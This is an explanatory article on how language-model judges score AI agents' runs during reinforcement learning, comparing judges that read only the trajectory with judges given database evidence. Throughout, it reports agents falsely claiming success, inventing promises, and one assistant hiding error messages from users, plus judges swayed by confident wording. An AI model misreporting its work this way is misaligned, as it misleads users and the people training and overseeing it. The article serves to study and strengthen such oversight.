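# Rewards for training AI agents: language-model judges that read only the record of a run, and judges that check the environment

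## How an agent's run is turned into a reward

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. The model calls software tools, or clicks and types on a screen, then reads the result and chooses its next step. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more common. For many tasks the score comes from a second language model, the judge, which reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. The judge often doesn't check the system on which the agent acted, so it can reward an agent that was asked to move a booking but moved the wrong one or none at all. The agent then learns from that reward. Some developers now give the judge evidence from the system itself.

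### What a run leaves behind

A trajectory is the record of an agent's run: the request, the agent's messages and reasoning, its actions, and what the environment returned after each action. For example, a customer might ask an airline's agent to move a Friday flight to Saturday morning. The agent looks up the reservation with one tool, lists Saturday's flights with another, calls a third to change the booking, and tells the customer that everything is in order. If the agent worked through the airline's website instead, the environment would return mostly screenshots.

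The environment state is what the airline's system stores, including the database row with the reservation's flight number and date, the row for any payment, and the customer's settings. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 artificial training environments, each with a small database as its state. The agent reads or writes to the database through tool calls and sees the results only in the tools' responses. Agents that work from screenshots see even less. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count application memory, files, databases and network conditions as parts of a hidden state, of which a screenshot gives partial evidence.

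The record of an agent's run may not match the state of the environment. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that announces an updated reservation and a refund of 686 dollars when the database has no record of either. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases where the agent claims to have completed the task but the environment state shows that it failed. Whether training rewards the false claim depends on who or what scores the run.

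### From rewards to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more likely. This does not require a worked example of the right behaviour. In agent training, the agent typically receives one score at the end of the attempt, either 1 for success or 0 for anything else. Hu and colleagues put the length of screen tasks at 50 to 200 steps, so a single score has to cover a long series of decisions.

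Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to turn those numbers into changes to the model. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for mathematical problems, as a less memory-intensive variant of an older algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization. The older algorithm trains an additional model to estimate how good a result to expect, while GRPO bases that estimate on the results of other attempts at the same task.

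One update runs as follows. The training program has the agent attempt the same task *G* times from the same starting state, with some randomness in its choices so that the runs differ. Each run *i* receives a reward *R*<sub>i</sub>. The program subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G) + \delta}$$

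The result *A*<sub>i</sub> is the run's advantage, which is positive if the run scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. *OR Else* (2026) explains that the small constant δ prevents division by zero. The program then changes the model's weights to make actions in runs with a positive advantage more probable and actions in runs with a negative advantage less probable. Standard versions also limit how much one update can change the model.

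Suppose the airline agent makes eight attempts at the rescheduling task and two of them receive a reward of 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded run has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other six about −0.58. In the basic version, every action in a run is assigned the run's advantage, so training makes a pointless extra search in a rewarded run more likely, as well as the step that moved the booking. A reward given by mistake affects the calculation in the same way as a correct one.

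If all eight runs in a group earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) associates this weakness with tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. The formula also divides by the standard deviation, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, enlarges the advantages in groups where scores hardly vary. For example, each rewarded run has an advantage of +1 when four of the eight are rewarded, but about +2.65 when it is the only one.

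### Where the reward comes from

Hu and colleagues sort the rewards for screen agents by mechanism into fixed rules, language-model judges, and scoring models trained for the purpose. Sorting them by the evidence they are based on is more useful for judging whether a booking really moved.

A rule-based check is a program that tests a fixed condition on the final state, or on the agent's answer, and returns pass or fail. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that includes airline bookings, the reward is 1 if the final environment state matches the task's specification and 0 otherwise. Such a check costs almost nothing to run, but it is expensive to set up because someone must define success precisely for each task beforehand and the program needs access to the state. Language models can now write the code cheaply. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 generate the verification code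 for their environments at about $2.21 per hundred samples. They still decided not to rely on that code alone, because it is reliable only if the state by itself shows whether the agent succeeded, and a timeout or a half-finished update can disrupt a rigid test.

A trajectory-only judge is a language model that decides whether a run succeeded by reading its trajectory, without checking the environment. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a function with two inputs: the thing being evaluated and any supporting material the developer supplies, such as a list of criteria or a model answer. These inputs include files, database records or the state of a screen only if someone copies them in. The judge needs one language-model call per run and only text as input, so it can be used with almost any task and environment.

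Studies often use "judge" for a model that sees even less than a trajectory-only judge does. A reply-only judge sees just the request and the agent's final reply. If the booking tool returned an error because Saturday's flight was full, and the agent wrote "all set" anyway, the trajectory-only judge would see the error but the reply-only judge wouldn't. A poor result for a reply-only judge is therefore weak evidence against judges that read the whole run. Other judges see part of the run. In some of Advani's tests, the judge read everything except the agent's closing message; in others it read only the user's requests and the tools' outputs. Interpreting any reported accuracy therefore requires knowing exactly what the judge saw.

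A state-grounded judge is a language model that receives evidence from the environment state in addition to the trajectory. In the version Wang and colleagues use, code inspects the database before and after the run and extracts the differences that matter for the task. GPT-5 reads these differences together with the trajectory and returns one of four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error. A completed run gets a reward of 1, a partially completed run gets 0.1, and a run with either kind of error gets 0. The calls to GPT-5 add about $1.80 per training step of at most 1,024 runs, or less than a fifth of a cent per run. A trajectory-only judge would incur most of that cost too, since it also has to read the trajectory. The state-grounded judge additionally needs an environment whose contents a program can read before and after each run, and code that picks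 out the relevant part.

### Why developers use judges

Training an agent produces too many runs for people to judge. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with eight runs for each of 256 tasks at every update. That makes 2,048 runs per update and about 262,000 over 128 updates. At one minute per run, a person would need more than 4,300 hours to read them all. Human raters also disagree with one another, which limits the consistency of their labels even when there is money to pay them (You and colleagues).

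Programs can handle those numbers, but only where somebody can formalize the goal. "Move my flight to Saturday morning" comes close to a condition on a database row, but "Find me a quiet hotel near the conference and explain your choice" does not, because many answers would be acceptable and part of the quality lies in the explanation. Developers use a language model for such tasks because it can apply written criteria to free text, and You and colleagues report that its judgments are close to human quality on many open-ended tasks.

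Sometimes there is no state to check. Yue and colleagues wanted their agent to practise with about 50,000 real-world tool interfaces, but found live services too costly, unstable and risky for privacy. They instead trained a language model to imitate the tools' responses, and stored responses for reuse. If an agent asks such a simulator to change a booking, it returns a plausible confirmation even though no booking exists. Any judge, or any person, therefore has only the trajectory as evidence.

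### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failed run that the judge rewards as a success, and a false negative is a successful run that it scores as a failure. A false success, in which the agent wrongly claims to have succeeded, becomes a false positive only if the judge accepts the claim. The table gives invented counts for 100 runs, 40 of which actually succeeded.

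| | Task done | Task not done |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the run | 36 (true positives) | 12 (false positives) |
| Judge fails the run | 4 (false negatives) | 48 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of passed runs that were successful, here 36 of 48, or 75%. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed, 36 of 40, or 90%. Agreement, which many papers call accuracy, is the share of all verdicts that are correct, 84 of 100. A stricter judge with 4 false positives and 12 false negatives would also have 84% agreement, but its precision would be 87.5% and its recall 70%, so agreement alone cannot distinguish the two judges.

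Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds, which may be very rarely at the start of training. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that completed 1.8% of its test tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, payment and shopping apps. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include 18 successes and 982 failures. The judge from the table, with its error rates unchanged, would pass about 16 of the successes and 196 of the failures, so only about one reward in thirteen would be deserved.

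"Agreement" can also mean how often different judges, or repeated runs of the same judge, give the same result. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score the same 100 trajectories five times each, and the reward flipped for 9.2% of them. For Qwen3.5, an open model, the share was 23.7%. These figures measure only noise, so a judge that made the same mistake all five times would count as perfectly consistent.

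### Two judges in use

AgentEvolver is a training system from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab that generates its own practice tasks. A language model explores an environment, writes tasks based on what it found, and extracts a reference solution for each task from the record of its exploration. The system then tests each solution and discards tasks whose solutions fail. During training, the judge compares the agent's trajectory with the reference solution, checks that it includes the essential steps or their equivalents, and gives zero to runs with irrelevant or hallucinated steps. The reference solution gives the judge evidence about the environment from before the run, but the judge has no evidence about the environment's state afterward.

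Training on invented tasks with the judge's rewards raised the small model's success rate on AppWorld from 1.8% to 23.2%, and raised a model twice its size from 18.0% to 44.3%. AppWorld's own programs measured success by testing the resulting state. Training on AppWorld's own tasks instead brought the two models to 16.1% and 46.1%. On a second benchmark, for function calling, both models did clearly better when trained on the benchmark's own tasks. These comparisons change the tasks along with the rewards, so they cannot isolate the judge's effect. A separate test did isolate it, and the agent barely improved with a naive judge that lacked the scoring principles and the reference solution. Zhai and colleagues don't report how often the judge's verdicts matched the true outcome.

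Yue and colleagues report how ParaAgent turns a run into a reward. A judge, a large open model from the Qwen3 family, reads the request, the visible tool results and the final answer. It checks whether the answer delivers everything the user asked for, whether the tool results support the answer's claims, and whether those results contain enough evidence for the task. A run earns 1.5 points if all three answers are a clear yes, and at most 0.5 otherwise. Finding and calling the expected tools can add up to 0.5 points, so most of the outcome reward depends on the judge. If a task has a programmatic evaluator, its score replaces the judge's.

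After an initial phase of imitation, reinforcement learning with these rewards raised the agent's success rate on ToolBench, a large tool-use benchmark, from 31.9% to 49.7%. Success on ToolBench is itself judged by a language model, GPT-4.1. On API-Bank, where a program compares the agent's calls with the correct ones, the success rate rose from 20% to 24%, or two more tasks out of fifty, while the accuracy of individual calls rose from 43.5% to 58.0%.

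To test the judge, Yue and colleagues labelled 100 trajectories by hand. The judge agreed with their labels on 89% of the verdicts about completeness, 83% of those about supported claims and 81% of those about sufficient evidence, and they conclude that it is reliable enough for training. But the full reward depends on all three answers together, and the separate figures imply only that the judge matched the labels on all three in between 53 and 81 of the 100 runs. The figures also don't separate false positives from false negatives. Because the tools in training were simulated, there was no stored booking to check either the judge or the human labels against, so agreement means only that the judge read the record much as a person would.

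## What a trajectory leaves out: the argument and tests with planted faults

A short argument shows that if a trajectory omits the fact that decides the verdict, no judge that reads only the trajectory can make up for the omission, however capable it is. Researchers have tested parts of this argument by planting faults in agents' runs. Because they choose the faults, they know the correct verdict without relying on anyone's labels.

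### Two runs with the same record

Suppose the airline agent handles the rescheduling request twice and the two trajectories are identical. Both times it picks the right reservation and flight, the booking tool returns "ok", and the agent tells the customer that the flight now leaves on Saturday. In the first run the database saves the change, but in the second the database server crashes just after the tool returns "ok", so the change is lost and the customer still has a seat on Friday.

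A judge's verdict depends on its input and, if the developer samples its output, on random numbers. Let *x* be the shared trajectory, *U* the random numbers and *J* the judge. Since *U* has nothing to do with what happened in the database,

$$\Pr[J(x, U) = \text{pass} \mid \text{change saved}] = \Pr[J(x, U) = \text{pass} \mid \text{change lost}]$$

A judge that passes the first run 90% of the time therefore also passes the second 90% of the time. A proof in *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) implies that any evaluator that receives equal observations of a valid and an invalid claim can never accept the valid one if it never accepts the invalid one.

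A more capable judge can at most guess better which case is more common. Suppose the database saved the change in 95 of 100 runs with this record. A judge that passes them all is right 95 times, which is the best any judge can do on average from the record alone, but it rewards five runs whose changes were lost. Failing them all would avoid those five errors but deny the reward to 95 successful runs.

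The argument applies only to runs with matching records, so it doesn't predict how often a judge is wrong overall. If tools rarely lose a change, a trajectory-only judge may be right nearly all the time. The argument also doesn't apply to a judge that can query the database, because the query result is an additional input that would differ between the two runs.

A judge could also decline to give a verdict, but it would do so equally often for both runs, withholding the deserved reward along with the undeserved one. It would also first have to detect that the evidence is insufficient. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested this on a related task, using 72 pairs of execution logs. In each pair, the fault had started at different steps, but the model's input was identical, byte for byte. Five models had to name the step where the fault began or report insufficient evidence. On detailed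 logs, Claude Opus 5 named a step in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. On sparse logs, none of the models named a step. Locating a fault differs from deciding whether a run succeeded, but the results suggest that a long, detailed record can make a model overlook missing evidence.

### When a tool's report is wrong

The booking example requires a tool that reports success for a change that the database doesn't keep. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish what a tool reports from what happens on the server, and describe several ways the two can differ. An operation with several parts may complete only some of them while the server still returns HTTP 200, the standard web code for success. A request can also time out after the server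 has carried it out, so the record contains an error although the booking has moved. A judge that relies on that error produces a false negative. Even a lookup right after a change can be misleading, because some systems answer from a copy of the data that hasn't been updated yet. Mansoor and colleagues injected these failures into a simulation, so their work doesn't establish how common such failures are in live services.

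*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested for false reports in 15 public research APIs, which programs use to query scientific databases. The test requests included plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong name for a filter. Ten services ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, up to 691 times too large, with a success code and no warning. Three silently dropped a filter whose value contained a typo, and six of the 14 services that allowed the test returned fewer records than requested without a warning. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one such fault.

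These figures show that a real service can return a success code with a result that doesn't answer the request. The researchers picked the mistakes, so the figures count services that can fail silently but don't measure how often they do. The requests only read data, so none of them could have lost a change.

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A judge can go wrong because the deciding fact is missing from the trajectory (missing evidence) or because the judge overlooks or discounts a fact that is there (misread evidence). The lost booking change is a case of missing evidence. So is a side effect on another record, as when moving the outbound flight also cancels the return flight but the tool reports only the new departure time. On a screen, a document can look finished although the agent never saved it, and an app can display a new setting it hasn't stored.

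A judge can misread evidence that is in the record. Suppose the customer's reservation is K7M2 and the tool's output shows that the agent changed K7N2, but the agent's closing message gives the correct code. A judge that relies on the message will miss the error, which it would have caught by comparing the codes. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a case in which an agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but the call that sent the email contained no attachment. The judge correctly marked the task's criterion as unmet.

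A stronger model or a better instruction can fix the misreading of K7N2, but neither can recover a change missing from the record. That takes further evidence, for example from a probe that inspects the live environment after the run. The agent's own account makes misreading more likely. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), changing only an agent's stated reasoning raised the judges' false positive rates.

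Whether evidence is missing depends partly on what the agent does next. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that after a planted fault, later tool calls may expose the true state, expose it only after the error has influenced the run, or never expose it. If the airline agent looks up the reservation again and the tool returns Friday, any careful judge can find the lost change in the trajectory. An agent can also remove evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an early formal analysis of feedback based on partial observations, gives the example of an assistant that installs graphics drivers and redirects the error messages so that the user never sees them. A human rater who sees no error may prefer this run to one in which the same installation fails with its errors visible.

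### Planted faults at a simulated support desk

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) is the most detailed test of what judges gain from the full record. It simulates a support desk for refund requests, with seven tools for tasks such as looking up an order, checking eligibility and issuing a refund. A script that follows the desk's written procedure produces a correct run for each request. A second program then makes one edit to the script's tool calls or its reply and replays the edited run in a fresh copy of the environment, so every tool output comes from the environment itself. Each faulty run therefore has a clean parent, the correct run for the same request. Mohammadi gave the judges 400 runs: 100 clean ones and 50 for each of six types of fault.

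Not all the faults make the outcome wrong. The refund tool pays out even if nobody has checked eligibility, so an agent can skip that step and still refund the right amount. A check on the final state would have passed 175 of the 300 faulty runs, because the customer's case still ended with the correct refund or referral to a human, and would have caught the other 125. Much of the test therefore concerns whether the agent followed the procedure, a broader question than whether it completed the task.

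Mohammadi uses "recall" for the share of faulty runs that a judge flags, whereas the recall in the earlier table of judge errors was the share of successful runs that it passes. A judge can achieve high recall in Mohammadi's sense by flagging a lot of everything. Paired discrimination corrects for this by subtracting how often the judge flags the clean parents:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[F(\tau_i) - F(\tau_i^{0})\right]$$

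Here *τ*<sub>i</sub> is a faulty run, *τ*<sub>i</sub><sup>0</sup> is its clean parent, and *F* is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that flags every faulty run and none of the clean parents has a Δ of +1. A judge that flags 76% of the faulty runs and 76% of their parents has a recall of 76% and a Δ of 0.

Two of the judges used the same open model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One read only the reply and was instructed not to report a fault just because it couldn't see the steps. The other read the full trajectory and was instructed to check each step against the procedure.

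| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step-checking judge: flagged | Step-checking judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
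| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| None (clean runs) | | 33% | | 0% | |

The reply-only judge's recall on the first four types of fault was between 34% and 76%, but it could not have detected the faults, because its input for each faulty run was identical to its input for the clean parent. In all 151 such pairs that Mohammadi could compare, it returned the same verdict, confidence and explanation. Its recall came from flagging certain kinds of reply, whether or not the run had a fault. It flagged 33 of the 50 clean runs that involved a refund or an order already refunded, and none of the 50 in which the agent correctly refused a refund for another reason. Faults that require a refund appear easiest to detect because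 they could only occur in the kinds of run that the judge already flagged often. When Mohammadi later ran the same prompt on a newer version of the model's serving software, recall on the four types dropped to between 20% and 26%, and Δ stayed at zero.

Those zeros follow from the identical-input argument, so they do more to confirm that the test works than to strengthen the case against reply-only judges. It is more useful to know that a judge that cannot detect a fault can still have a recall of 76% for it. Many evaluations of judges would miss this because they report recall by type of fault without clean parents.

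With the full trajectory, the same model flagged all 200 faults of these types and none of the 100 clean runs. A follow-up test showed that the judge needed to see the steps to catch any of these faults, and that the number it caught then depended on its instructions. Telling it to check each step didn't help when it saw only the reply. When it saw every step but had to base its objections on the reply, Δ on these faults was +0.69. It still caught every refund that was unauthorised or unchecked, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups.

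These results support the argument, since one model could not tell faulty runs from clean ones until its input differed between them, and then did so perfectly. They also count against the view that a judge always needs access to the environment. The support desk's tools report truthfully and every planted fault changes the full trajectory, so the record contained everything the step-checking judge needed, and a modest open model could identify the faulty runs from it alone. The test did not include a refund that failed despite a believable confirmation.

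### What the step-checking judge misread

The step-checking judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, although its input contained the evidence it needed. In one run, the reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but no tool output mentioned a subscription and no call had cancelled one. The judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure correctly. In 39 of its 41 misses, the judge discussed the reply in its written reasoning, and in 11 of them it mentioned the invented promise and accepted it.

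Even the 18% detection rate overstates the judge's ability, because it came almost entirely from one of Mohammadi's four invented sentences. The judge flagged that sentence, an apology with a ten-euro voucher, all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. Taking a majority vote over three samples tripled the cost without improving detection, because the samples mostly made the same mistake. For 32 of the 42 promises that the vote missed, none of the three samples had flagged the run.

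For training rewards, this failure is more worrying than a missed lookup of the refund policy would be, because in an invented promise, as in a false success, the agent claims to have done something it didn't do. The judge's perfect score on procedural faults is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an agent that announces a change it never made.

Mohammadi also had the 14B model handle 60 requests itself. A program that checks the rules and the outcome found 13 of these runs faulty, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged six of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it passed, the agent had looked up the order, done nothing further, and sent a reply that sounded as if the request had been resolved. The sample is small, and the same model played both agent and judge, but the gap suggests that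 planted faults can be easier to spot than an agent's own.

A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. By recall alone it would be the best judge in the study, at 99%, but its Δ was about −0.01. Still, it named the step that Mohammadi had altered in 222 of its 297 correct detections. The model evidently got some information from the trajectory, but its decision to flag a run didn't depend on it. The experiment used one small model and one prompt, so it can't show whether the model or the prompt caused this.

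*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a similar method for judges that compare two trajectories and pick the better one. It damages a copy of a correct trajectory in one of nine ways, such as changing an argument, swapping one tool for another, dropping a step or cutting the run off halfway. KC calls a judge's failure to notice a wrong value in a tool call "argument blindness". The paper reports measurements for only one judge, with 7 billion parameters, and only on written answers, so it has no results yet for judges of trajectories. All nine edits change the text the judge reads, so they can reveal when a judge misreads evidence, but they can't reproduce a case where a change to the environment is lost and the record stays the same.

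### A judge whose tools misreport

Dip and colleagues tested a judge with a tool that returns a wrong result but reports success, a condition missing from the support desk. Agents built on seven open models had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The researchers planted faults that made the server return a plausible but wrong number every time the agent asked. The catalogue returned only counts, so the agents couldn't inspect the records themselves. Without any safeguard, 74.0% of their answers were wrong.

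The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, rated the results, and in one version of the test the surrounding software blocked any result the judge flagged. This barely helped, and 70.8% of answers were still wrong. The researchers then gave the same judge the results of extra queries that test whether the counts are consistent. For example, the number of large red items plus the number of red items that aren't large must equal the number of red items. If the service ignores the condition on size, the sum comes out too high. When the judge had this evidence and the software blocked the results it flagged, only 6.1% of answers were wrong.

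The comparison changes only the evidence and keeps the judge and its power to block the same, so it is the most direct test of missing evidence among these studies. It is limited as a guide to rewards because the agents were reading data and the judge intervened during the run instead of scoring it afterward. The extra queries also exposed wrong counts without supplying the right ones, so in 90.4% of the runs with faults the agents answered that the count couldn't be determined. A judge that only assigns rewards wouldn't need the right count, but it would need to accept correct results reliably. This judge flagged 13.9% of the runs without faults in a version of the test where its verdict was only advice.

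Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, 2026) ran into the same problem when they built a monitor for agents with faulty tools. One of the faults makes a tool return only part of the requested data. An agent that received half the rows of a sales table reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The first version of the monitor asked a language model whether the agent had fabricated its answer. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. They attribute this to the model judging something it couldn't verify.

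They replaced most of that judgment with code that compares the answer with the tools' outputs. Together with warnings during the run, the new version reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. Such code can catch a number that appears in no output, but it would still accept the $32,000, because the rows the agent received add up to exactly that total.

### Judges that follow the value in view

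Developers can also remove evidence when they shorten a long trajectory before passing it to the judge. The full record still contains that evidence, but the identical-input argument depends on what the judge receives. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how this shortening affects judges that check a single value in a tool call, such as a reservation code.

One test placed the correct value in the output of an earlier tool call, in a list with seven wrong ones. The output was cut after 1,000 characters, so the judge could see the correct entry if it came second in the list but not if it came last. At least one wrong value was visible in both cases. The test measured how often a judge scored a correct value above a wrong one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The four judges did so between 92% and almost 100% of the time when the correct entry was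 visible, and between 40% and 49% when it was hidden. When it was hidden and compared only with the visible wrong value, the rates fell to between 27% and 40%, so the judges usually scored the wrong value higher. Three of the judges were also given the uncut history, and the rates for all three rose above 98%.

Judges can misread even an uncut record and reject correct values, which produces false negatives. If a user doesn't mention an option, the correct value is often the default in the tool's documentation. Ma and colleagues tested seven judges on a benchmark with uncut records and access to that documentation. All seven accepted correct defaults less often than correct values from the conversation, by between 14 and 51 percentage points. Repeating the default in the input changed acceptance by at most 6 points. Adding a short text that stated which value to expect and why did help. Another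 model wrote this text after reading the full history without seeing the proposed value. For the 142 defaults that this model endorsed, acceptance rose to between 73% and 88%.

The judges followed such texts even when the texts were wrong. Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in each text with an incorrect one and left the rest unchanged. On the two benchmarks where the incorrect values came from real models' errors, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points and their acceptance of incorrect ones rose by 20 to 58. The judges were specialised scoring models and open language models with up to 27 billion parameters, and larger models may be harder to mislead. If the pattern holds for evidence from the environment, a database reading that names the wrong reservation could turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

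## Audits of judges against known outcomes

Planted faults show what a judge can miss, but they may differ from the mistakes real agents make. Researchers have therefore also tested judges on ordinary runs, comparing the judges' verdicts with human labels or with a program's check of the final state.

### False success among customer-service agents

Advani collected 9,876 trajectories from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench. In these runs, eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, handled requests from simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The benchmark's check of the final state counted 8,146 runs as successes and 1,730 as failures.

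To find the false successes among these failures, Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for set phrases. "Successfully" and "you're all set" counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as admissions of failure. Advani labeled runs with only a claim as false successes (616), runs with only an admission as honest failures (753), and runs with both or neither as ambiguous (361). Human labels matched the pattern matching on 91.5% of 200 false successes and honest failures checked by hand.

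False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail domains, but only 3% in telecom. Because most runs succeeded, false successes were about one in ten of all runs in airline and retail, and 15 of 4,050 in telecom. In telecom the simulated customer can check the state independently, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the run ends. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, since only one domain works this way and it differs from the others in many respects.

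The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in its false successes it tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

On AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field, so Advani didn't need to interpret any wording. The benchmark's programs separately test the state of the apps. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail". The other two reported a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of these (75.8%) they reported success. Of their 2,014 reports of success, about 71% were wrong. These agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the tau2-bench figures are a better guide to current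 agents.

### How well judges separated real from false success

Advani then gave a sample of the tau2-bench runs to five judges. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, from 0 to 1. Advani converted each answer into a failure score. For example, "not completed" with a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.7, and "completed" with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.1.

A good judge gives false successes higher failure scores than real ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how reliably it does so:

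$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr[s_F > s_T] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s_F = s_T]$$

Here *s*<sub>F</sub> is the score of a randomly chosen false success and *s*<sub>T</sub> the score of a randomly chosen real success. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the judge tends to rank the two the wrong way round. The measure doesn't depend on the threshold a developer sets for passing a run. If a judge's AUROC is near 0.5, requiring more confidence before giving a reward won't help much.

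Each judge worked under five conditions. In three of them, it read the full trajectory, the trajectory without the agent's closing message, or only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results. In the other two, it read the full trajectory with either a checklist or an instruction to go through it turn by turn. Three judges also received the benchmark's specification of the task, including the expected actions.

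| Judge | AUROC, full trajectory | Best of the five conditions | With the task's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

No combination exceeded 0.65. The sample had only about 95 false successes and 105 real ones, so chance alone can shift each figure by about 0.04, and the order of the judges means little. The comparison covers only the most deceptive failures. It leaves out honest ones, which judges catch more easily, so the figures understate how well the judges would do on all failures.

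Giving judges the specification didn't help, even though it let them compare the expected actions with the agent's tool calls. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. But the text format described for trajectories cuts tool arguments after 200 characters and results after 300, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the judges read this shortened version. If they did, some of the apparent misreading was due to missing evidence.

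Advani points to confident closing language as a cue that misled the judges. Three of the judges gave higher failure scores, by 0.27 to 0.36 on average, to runs that ended by admitting failure than to runs that ended by claiming success. That gap is weak evidence alone, since runs that admit failure often contain plainer signs of trouble. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of such runs to announce success and left the tool calls unchanged. The new wording reversed the verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 of 45 runs each. Closing language can't be the whole explanation, however, because hiding the closing message didn't raise any judge's AUROC above 0.64.

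The best AUROC in the AppWorld test was 0.54, but this figure doesn't show how often the judges would reward a failed run. The three judges saw only the sequence of API calls, in some versions with the task, and never what the calls returned. All 200 runs were failures. The agent falsely claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. A judge that correctly failed every run with equal confidence would therefore score 0.5. The result shows only that the judges couldn't tell from the calls which agents had admitted failure. Advani believes the judges took long and complex sequences of calls as a sign of completion.

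### Simple text classifiers

Much simpler programs predicted false success in the tau2-bench runs better than the judges did. Advani counted the words and word pairs in each run, gave more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and trained standard statistical classifiers to predict false success from the counts. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks absent from the training data. A small neural language model trained for the same purpose did no better. The classifiers take about a millisecond per prediction, compared with about four seconds for a call to a judge.

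The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark, while the judges saw no examples. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge. The labels also favour the classifiers, which count phrases, because a run is labelled a false success only if it contains a phrase such as "has been processed". But these phrases don't explain most of the result. When training and test runs could share tasks, a classifier that never saw the closing message scored 0.92, and one that saw only the closing message scored 0.93.

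Advani also reports that when each method flags the 10% of runs it rates most suspicious, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the two test sets contained different proportions of false successes. The accompanying precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs but nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of its runs.

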